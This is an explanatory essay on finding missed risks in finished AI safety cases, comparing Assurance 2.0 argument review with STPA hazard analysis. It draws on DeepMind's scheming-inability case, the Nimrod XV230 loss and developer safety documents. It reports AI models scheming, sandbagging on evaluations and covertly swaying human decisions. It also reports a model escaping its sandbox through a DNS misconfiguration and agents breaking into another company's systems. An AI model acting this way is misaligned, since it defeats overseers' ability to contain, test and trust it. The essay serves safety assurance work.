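# Checking finished AI safety cases for missed risks with systematic hazard analysis

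## What a safety case is and how it can leave a risk out

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that people can safely use a particular system for a stated purpose and in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries including car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. In 2024, several groups of researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this.

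A reader can test a finished safety case step by step, asking whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together establish the conclusion. But if its authors never thought of a risk, the case contains no claim about that risk to test. One remedy is to carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic procedure for identifying a system's dangerous states and their causes, after the safety case is complete, and then compare the two. This comparison, called a coverage check, is meant to find coverage gaps, which are significant risks that the safety case omits or addresses inadequately.

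### Claims and evidence

A claim is a statement in a safety case that must be true for the case's conclusion to hold. The conclusion is the top claim. The people writing the case break it down into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a record or an analysis to support it. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI agent that writes and runs code on the company's network, inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). A very small, invented safety case for this agent could look like this.

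| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe enough for the company's engineers to use on the internal network for six months | The three sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | The agent cannot send company code to the outside | A test in which security staff tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and failed |
| Sub-claim 2 | Human reviewers catch harmful code before it runs on live systems | A trial in which reviewers found 48 of 50 planted faults |
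| Sub-claim 3 | Staff can stop the agent within one minute | Logs of four drills |

A safety case still needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The trial with planted faults supports the second sub-claim only if those faults resemble the ones the agent would produce, and somebody has to show that they do. Feakins and colleagues found this step missing from one published framework for AI safety cases, which placed evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack.

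The top claim also assumes that leaked code, harmful code on live systems and an agent that staff cannot stop are the only serious dangers, but the table does not state this assumption. All three sub-claims could be true while the agent copies customers' medical records into a report that every employee can open. A reviewer who works through the table row by row will not find this danger, because no row covers it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that without a systematic method of identifying hazards, it is impossible to be highly certain that no significant risk is missing. The paper recommends one such method and gives no measurements to support this argument. The table supports at least the weaker point that true sub-claims do not guarantee a complete list of dangers.

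A "finished" safety case here means a version complete enough for somebody to base a decision on, though later versions may follow. Guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) treats writing a safety case as an iterative process that starts while a project is still a concept and continues through development and manufacture until the equipment is in service. Feakins and colleagues extend the process until the system is taken out of use.

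### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. Mylius lists six for an AI company that lets an agent work on the company's research code, including the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, the loss of reputation and the loss of the company's capacity to operate. All six are losses to the company, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might also consider other parties, and gives harm to national security as an example. Analysts derive hazards from the listed losses, so they are unlikely to look for the causes of a loss that nobody has listed.

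A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Mylius takes this definition from a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that examines how people, organisations and software control one another. The first hazard on Mylius' list is that the agent sends sensitive data to outside parties, which could cause four of the six losses. Negating this hazard gives the requirement that the agent must not send sensitive data to outside parties.

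Older safety methods define a hazard as a potential source of harm, which typically arises when a component fails. Under the newer definition, a hazard can exist without any failure. For example, an agent that works as its designers intended but has access to files it does not need can be part of a hazardous state. An analyst who looks only for failures would miss this hazard.

In conventional safety engineering, engineers identify the hazards before arguing that a system is safe. They then assess how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and put controls in place. Feakins and colleagues describe this work as the basis of the safety case, which should reflect each of these steps. If the engineers overlook a hazard at the start, it will usually be missing from the safety case too, because they will not have assessed its risk or designed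 a control for it.

### Four kinds of coverage gap

Coverage gaps arise in several ways, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains examples of most of them. In it, Phuong and colleagues argue that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

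A safety case may omit a risk entirely, as the invented case above omits the medical records. The outside reviewers point to a similar omission in DeepMind's safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger). DeepMind evaluates dangerous capabilities under three headings: misuse by people, machine-learning research and development, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Harm that requires both a malicious person and a misaligned model does not fit under any single heading, and the reviewers conclude that the framework does not cover such combinations.

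A safety case can also name a risk but lack adequate evidence for the claim that deals with it. Part of DeepMind's argument rests on the claim that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Phuong and colleagues label the evidence for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they describe as an intuitive analogy. That gives a decision-maker little reason to believe that the risk is under control.

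A third way a safety case can leave out a risk is through a false assumption or an unjustified statement of scope. The company in the invented case might write that attacks on outside websites are out of scope because the sandbox has no connection to the internet. Similar isolation failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model in training got limited access to the internet by exploiting a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network addresses. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome does not report that OpenAI had written a safety case that assumed the isolation would hold. If one had, it would have left out everything the model could do with an internet connection.

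Finally, the authors may leave a risk to another safety case or team that does not cover it. Suppose the company's authors write that the security department handles stolen passwords, but that department's safety case covers only human staff. Each document looks reasonable when read alone. DeepMind's papers may have a gap of this kind. Its researchers have elsewhere described mistakes, and structural risks from many interacting agents, as separate categories of risk, but the outside reviewers found neither in the safety framework. The reviewers also could not tell whether Phuong and colleagues meant harm from mistakes to be in scope. If the authors left it for someone else to cover, the framework does not assign it to anyone.

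A safety case can leave something out without having a gap. For example, a case for a model's use in one department may properly exclude another department, provided that the boundary is real and somebody covers the other side. The four kinds of gap differ in how easily a reader can notice them. A reader can find weak evidence by following up the references. An assumption is stated in the text, but finding out that it is false takes knowledge of the actual system. To find a failed handover, the reader has to open the second document. An absent risk isn't mentioned in the text at all, so the reader has to identify it from another source.

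### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-documented failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire during a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the later inquiry, recounted in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that fuel had leaked and an exposed hot pipe had ignited it. The pipe was part of the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air through a bay beside one of the fuel tanks.

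BAE Systems, the contractor, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it "missed the key dangers", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on the review.

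A safety case can list a hazard that nobody has properly assessed, as happened with the Nimrod. Hazard H73 was a catastrophic fire at the duct that later ignited the fuel. According to the review's own summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it delivered its work. H73 was in both groups. The project team later rated it "Tolerable", so the finished safety case included a known route to the loss of the aircraft as an acceptable risk.

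The RAF's Board of Inquiry had reached a similar view before Haddon-Cave. Its members could not examine the wreckage because it lay in an area with Taliban activity. According to FlightGlobal, the contributing factors they named included an "overly optimistic" categorisation of the danger from having fuel and hot-air components in the same bay. Both inquiries therefore traced part of the cause to the rating of a hazard that the engineers had already recorded.

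Three organisations had the chance to notice, and the review gives several reasons why none did. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. Many of these carried only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required, without settling who would deal with the hazard. The review's summary describes the MOD team and the QinetiQ representatives as "lulled into a false sense of security". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted the document with little review or challenge. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review also found that auditors examined how safety cases had been produced and not their content.

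Information that could have changed the rating was also missing. The review's thirteenth chapter, reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, covers warnings that management did not sufficiently heed between 1998 and 2006, as resources shrank and demands on the fleet grew. Nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures, so engineers had neither record to help them estimate how often leaking fuel might meet a hot duct.

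Of the four kinds of gap, H73 is a risk that the authors named without adequate evidence that it was under control. A checker who only looked for each known hazard somewhere in the safety case would have passed it. To catch it, they would have had to ask about its status and the evidence behind its rating. The Nimrod case is weak support for always doing a fresh hazard analysis, because the hazard log already contained the answer, and a person with access to the log and the patience to go through the open entries could have found it. A second analysis can also become what Haddon-Cave later called "paper safety", as the first did.

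### What AI developers produce in late 2026

OpenAI has gone furthest in public towards adopting the term. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but for now it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

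The post offers early guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and run live monitoring that automatically pauses a training run. To find dangers, the guidelines recommend repeated red-teaming, in which the developer's own testers mount attacks, using partly trained models to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and in every service the model could reach. Red-teaming is better suited to finding ways through existing barriers than to discovering that a barrier is missing somewhere no one has thought to attack.

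OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases into its process, with a safety review at each stage. The protection has four layers: alignment of the model, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions or answers, and monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain capable models. According to ITHome, it then rebuilt its internal research systems, cut its training environments off from the live internet, and installed a control that lets staff stop a model's further output within 35 seconds. Learning from incidents is sensible, but it can add a hazard to the list only after that hazard has appeared.

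OpenAI's safety documents each cover different ground, and a risk can be missed between them. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning training and exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. An ordinary but harmful error by a model that OpenAI's staff use on internal infrastructure seems to fall outside both documents. The November post has a part on internal deployment, which includes alignment testing and close monitoring, and a coverage check would have to establish whether that part covers such an error.

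Anthropic publishes risk reports, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets out its reasoning more explicitly than the other public documents. It also partly explains where its hazards came from, citing the research literature and the authors' own threat modelling. The authors did not publish the working documents that a conventional safety engineer would expect alongside it, such as a hazard list, an estimate of each risk and the resulting safety requirements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* records that, if these documents exist, the reviewers had no access to them. The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in its decision to deploy the model or had meant it as research.

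Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. As of September 2025, they mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting exercises, but none described a systematic method of identifying hazards. This finding is a year old and covers only what the companies wrote, so it doesn't show what they do in private. But without a description of the method, nobody outside the company can tell whether a risk is missing because the developer examined and dismissed it or because no one raised it.

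Feakins and colleagues see a deeper fault in AI safety cases up to early 2026. In their account, the argument in these cases is mostly that a system is safe to release because tests at the point of deployment found nothing bad. They contrast this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, with testing as one step among many. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs partly meet this criticism because they move the argument to a point before the model is complete, but they do not supply the list of hazards on which Feakins and colleagues would base it.

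Outside assessors may find some of what the developers overlook. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, saying that one purpose was to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases. The assignments differ a good deal in how well they could reveal a gap. Apollo Research will assess four claims fixed in advance, all about a single danger: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce has the more open task of looking for what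 is missing from OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

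## The view that the argument should be reviewed claim by claim

Argument review tests the reasoning and evidence of a safety case claim by claim. Its most developed form is Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. They designed it for assurance cases, which include safety cases. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used the method in their April 2026 paper.

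### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, begin with the limits of testing. A catastrophic failure in an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type, which means no more than about one critical failure in a billion hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failure is only about 50%. Showing the required rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

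Engineers get round this because they have other reasons to trust the system. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, a failure-free test lets them expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. The argument in the safety case has to justify that prior confidence, so a flaw in the argument can matter more than another month of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that engineers understand the system almost completely, but nobody understands a large language model that well. Prior confidence is therefore harder to justify for AI, and reviewers have more reason to examine how a developer justifies it.

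Reviewing the argument also guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. The people who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, note that outside review helps but is usually infrequent and comes late in the work. They therefore want the people writing the case to look for objections at every step and record what they find.

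### One claim, step by step

The invented safety case for a coding agent contained the claim that human reviewers catch harmful code before it runs on live systems. The evidence was a trial in which the reviewers found 48 of 50 planted faults.

A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 first checks whether the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows if its premises are true. This is mostly a check of structure. The argument must have a single top claim, every part must connect to it, and every branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, but a structural check can't determine whether the premises are true.

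The next step is to separate what the company measured from what it wants to conclude. It measured how many planted faults reviewers found (48 of 50), and it wants to conclude that they will catch the harmful code the agent writes. Asking what a measurement means can sometimes reveal that something is missing from it, as Bloomfield and Rushby show with an example from the Second World War. Damaged American aircraft returned from missions with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The figures seemed to support putting armour on the fuselage, but they came only from aircraft that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

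Then the reviewer weighs the evidence. It is natural to ask how probable the claim is, given the trial. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to know how much likelier the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One of the measures they use comes from the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. For a claim C and evidence E:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

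Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A weight of zero means that the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim.

Suppose that reviewers good enough to make the claim true would do this well 90% of the time. If the planted faults were textbook errors, reviewers who would miss the agent's own mistakes might still do this well half the time. The ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8, so someone who started with even odds on the claim should put it at about 64%. If the company had planted faults from the agent's own past work, poor reviewers might do this well only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be 18, and the same person should put the claim at about 95%. The score is 48 out of 50 in both cases, but the score on textbook faults gives little reason to believe the claim. All these probabilities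 are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on them. They think asking the question informally, with answers such as "low" or "high", already gives much of the benefit.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as it would be if the planted faults were too easy to find. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The trial also supplies one of these, because the reviewers missed two faults and the claim allows for no misses. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The company can resolve a defeater by refuting it or by changing the system or the safety case. It might reword the claim to say that reviewers catch most harmful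 code. The top claim would then no longer follow unless the company added a claim about the code that gets through, for instance that staff can quickly restore the previous version.

A long list of answered objections can also mislead. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording, for each defeater, why the authors raised or dismissed it, what they assumed and how serious it would be. A reader can then check whether the authors chose objections that were easy to answer.

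Some doubts will remain, such as whether the company's reviewers might become less careful as the agent writes more code. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow a finished case to contain an unrefuted defeater only if the people making the case have accepted it as a residual risk, and they want all but negligible risks eliminated. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts their categories of residual doubt to AI and adds one for doubts about the outside world, such as assumptions about the setting in which people will use the system.

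Finally, a separate team can write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Here the team might argue that the company held the trial in a quiet week and that busy reviewers will approve code without reading it. The counter-case succeeds if it contains even one strong defeater that the company cannot answer.

All this produces a list of doubts and answers, but it is much harder to turn that list into a trustworthy probability that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all 12 proposals it examined for calculating confidence in a case could give implausible results. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own 2024 formulas for general use after developing ones they consider more precise.

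### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the fullest public use of these steps on an AI safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, helped design the review and co-wrote the paper, so the review demonstrates the method but is not an independent test of it.

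DeepMind's argument has two branches. In the first, it claims that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge. In the second, it claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

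The reviewers first read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0. Each then read DeepMind's paper and noted concerns alone, to avoid influencing one another. As a group, they examined the safety case's scope, purpose, structure and logic, and the decision it was supposed to support. They then built a model of the system, brainstormed risk pathways, meaning routes by which the AI model could cause severe harm, and worked out four of them in detail. In parallel, they weighed the evidence, looked for counter-examples and read the literature that DeepMind cited. They turned to the counter-cases last. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, an attitude they took from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and critic of safety cases.

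Reviewers noticed many of the concerns on the first reading, and those with more experience in AI and safety assurance noticed more. This makes it hard to say how much the formal steps added, although the reviewers had studied the method the week before. They also raised a few points on the first reading that they never developed in the later steps. One was that DeepMind treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.

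The finished list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind's researchers had already acknowledged in their own paper. For example, they had noted that a model may act faster than its overseers and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risks these objections left or explain why those risks were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, that omission makes the case incomplete, even though the researchers were open about the problems.

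### Two accidents and a premise

DeepMind's stealth requirement is based on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers challenged this premise by looking for cases in which it had turned out to be false.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary controls let the change through without anyone having to hide it. If people can cause severe harm without any stealth, the premise cannot show that an AI system would need a great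 deal of it.

CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital because only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind could reply that both examples were accidents, while its paper is about deliberate and covert sabotage. That reply would defend a narrower claim about scheming, but not the top claim as DeepMind wrote it, which is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

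### How the evidence and the counter-cases came out

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They used a five-point scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, neutral and disconfirmation. No claim received a rating of strong confirmation.

| Claim | Confirmation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
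| The stealth tests reflect the stealth a model would need in real use | Moderate | Some tests do require concealment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate | It did poorly on the most relevant tests |
| It lacks the stealth of the best humans | Weak | The tests may be too narrow, and surrounding software may add to its abilities |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak | The tests cover only part of what DeepMind means by the term |
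| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate | It did not reliably show the behaviour the tests look for |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak | Awareness could build up through stored or supplied information, which the tests leave out |

DeepMind's conclusion depends on what the model could do in actual use. The evidence for that is weak, though the evidence on how the model did in the tests is reasonably good. The reviewers gave no numerical weights, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two who did this work found it valuable as a discipline, but said the outputs "were not directly useful". This part of Assurance 2.0 therefore has less practical support than the search for defeaters.

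The three counter-cases are arguments against premises on which DeepMind's conclusion depends, not arguments that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm. They are more modest than the counter-case Bloomfield and Rushby described in 2020, which is an argument for the opposite of the top claim.

One counter-case is that the tests cannot show that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Six arguments support it, and any one of them would be enough if it were strong. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support. DeepMind also acknowledges that the model may have done badly on purpose (sandbagging) and does not rule this out.

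Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. An AI system can produce more than people can realistically check, and DeepMind has commercial reasons to check less. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

The remaining counter-case is the reviewers' challenge that DeepMind tests the product but says almost nothing about the organisation around it. Developers update models continually, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The model might also have access to the software that tests it. And DeepMind describes no one with the authority to stop a deployment when commercial pressure grows. The reviewers took this challenge from normal practice in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where regulators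 do not accept product tests alone. They could see what DeepMind had left out because they knew what safety cases in other industries contain.

### Findings that needed more than the text

Several of the review's findings needed only careful reading. The top claim was broader than the argument supporting it. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or within the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also checked the references. DeepMind cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, but that paper also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

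The reviewers needed a second document to make other findings. One was that risks combining misuse and misalignment fall into a gap between DeepMind's categories, which the safety case does not mention. The reviewers noticed this when they asked which part of the full range of risks the case was supposed to cover, and compared that part with the categories in the framework. A reviewer who only checked whether each claim followed from the ones below it would have had no reason to do this.

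To get further, the reviewers had to describe the system themselves, because DeepMind's paper did not. Their description has eleven components. Two are human roles, setting the task and reviewing the work. Three are software components that run the agent, assemble the information it receives and store its memory. One is the language model. The other five control access, connect the agent to its tools, monitor it, keep logs and handle incidents. DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. The full description let the reviewers see that the rest of the system might supply information or access that DeepMind assumed the model would have to obtain by its own abilities. At least four of the 20 defeaters are based on this possibility.

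The reviewers departed furthest from DeepMind's text in the risk pathways. Two of the four start with a misaligned model, which either weakens safety measures that later models depend on or causes harm directly. The other two start with people. In one, staff hand over more and more work to AI systems until they no longer understand it well enough to notice that something has gone wrong. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without strong oversight, even if the model is perfectly aligned. In the other, an employee makes an ordinary mistake, such as giving an agent far more access than its task requires or approving its code in a hurry. The reviewers worked out three such scenarios, none of which requires the model to have stealth or situational awareness, and judged all of them moderately plausible.

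These last two pathways would remain open even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct. The reviewers had already seen from the safety case's wording that its top claim was too broad, but they needed the pathways to identify which dangers the claim covered and the argument ignored. Still, six people with limited information about DeepMind brainstormed the pathways. The plausibility ratings are judgements, and the reviewers do not argue that the list is complete.

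### Reviews with more access

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent part of their time reconstructing information the company could have given them. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. METR has had more of this kind of access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that its models might carry out sabotage. The company said it wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and it published an internal review alongside. Anthropic also gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that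 the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed.

In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, again without redactions. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but said that more analysis would help in some places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It expected Anthropic to change the public report to resemble that version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report on AI systems automating research and development. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and again shared unpublished material with METR.

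Under this arrangement, METR could read redacted passages and say whether they supported the conclusion, which DeepMind's reviewers could not do from a public report. The developer can also correct the report during the review. Access helps less with risks that the developer never considered. METR summarises Anthropic's case and then assesses its information and rigour, so it starts from the risks that Anthropic chose to discuss. The May review covers a single section, and a danger that belonged in no section would have been outside its scope. Reviewers who know a company's systems well may still think of such a danger themselves. The two sets of reviews differ in developer, document and reviewer, so comparing them cannot show how much the access alone helped.

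### How an unmentioned risk gets through

Assurance 2.0 does address missing risks. When a safety case divides its top claim into one part for each hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby require a "side-claim" that its authors have identified every hazard and considered them all, separately and in combination. The invented case for the coding agent has no such claim, and a competent reviewer would object at once. The requirement is an advantage over a looser reading because it makes the authors defend the completeness of their list.

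But the reviewer still would not know that the agent might expose customers' medical records. To raise a defeater, the reviewer has to challenge something in the argument. If the argument doesn't mention a risk, the reviewer can only challenge the side-claim, and anyone can object to any safety case that "this list may be incomplete". The company could respond by describing the workshop where it drew up the list. To press the objection, the reviewer needs an example of a hazard the company missed, and finding one requires knowing what the agent can read and where its output goes. Bloomfield and Rushby in effect accept this, since they suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a well-accepted hazard analysis was carried out diligently.

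Counter-cases have a similar limitation. A team that starts from nothing may think of dangers missing from the original case, but Bloomfield and Rushby worry that it will also raise many irrelevant objections. They suggest starting from the original case and turning its claims into sources of doubt. This keeps the counter-case relevant, but the counter-case then starts with the same list of dangers as the original.

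Argument review therefore works best when the safety case contains a claim that is wrong or poorly supported. DeepMind stated its premise about human oversight, so the reviewers could look for counter-examples and found CrowdStrike. DeepMind's paper contained no claim about employees who give an agent too much access, and the reviewers identified that danger by working out how the system would operate and who would use it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assessors review the developers' work rather than repeat it, but may commission independent analyses that could lead to changes in the case.

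## The view that the system should be analysed afresh

Nancy Leveson of MIT thinks that people who want to know whether a system is dangerous should start by studying the system and looking for ways it could cause harm, rather than by reviewing an argument about its safety. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, is a procedure for doing this. A coverage check applies the same idea to a finished safety case.

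### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In lecture slides titled *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that people can always argue that something is safe, and produce supporting evidence, whether or not it is. When people set out to prove that a system is safe, confirmation bias leads them to the evidence for safety, and they build their argument from it.

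This bias can affect which questions people ask, as well as how they read the answers. Suppose a team has to show that human reviewers catch a coding agent's harmful code. It will probably run a trial of the reviewers. It has little reason to spend a week reading the agent's file permissions, because nothing it found there would help establish the claim.

Leveson does not think reviewers solve the problem. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. In the mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who write the cases. Two days later she added in the same discussion that review will not help when the methods of analysis are inadequate. She also said that most of the published safety cases she had seen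 were incorrect, though this is her impression rather than a survey result.

She advises changing the psychological goal from "confirmation" to "exploration", according to a software engineer's notes on her talk at an MIT workshop, which quote her final slide (Surfing Complexity, *All we can do is find problems*, 2020). In practice this means trying to show that the system is unsafe, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did.

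### Replies from people who use safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby share the concern about confirmation bias and propose building doubt into the safety case through defeaters and counter-cases. They also worry about the opposite mistake, excessive caution, which can lead authors to collect unnecessary evidence and can even lead to the rejection of good systems.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* goes further and accepts that a developer writing a safety case is engaging in motivated reasoning. It proposes giving other people the opposite motive, so that the developer makes the strongest case for safety while opponents look for gaps. The paper also lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority among the biases likely to affect safety cases. Any of these could also affect a team carrying out a hazard analysis.

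Peter Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating the North Sea oil industry for the British government, answered Leveson's 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts her point about bias and says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging offshore safety cases. Challenging them this way takes many skilled people. By Leveson's count, the UK had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs and Norway had about 100 staff overseeing 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

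The two also disagree about results, and the accident record does little to settle the argument. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British offshore rules improved hazard identification. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Both writers acknowledge that there are few rigorous studies, and Wilkinson adds that major accidents are too rare for anyone to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other factors.

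Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

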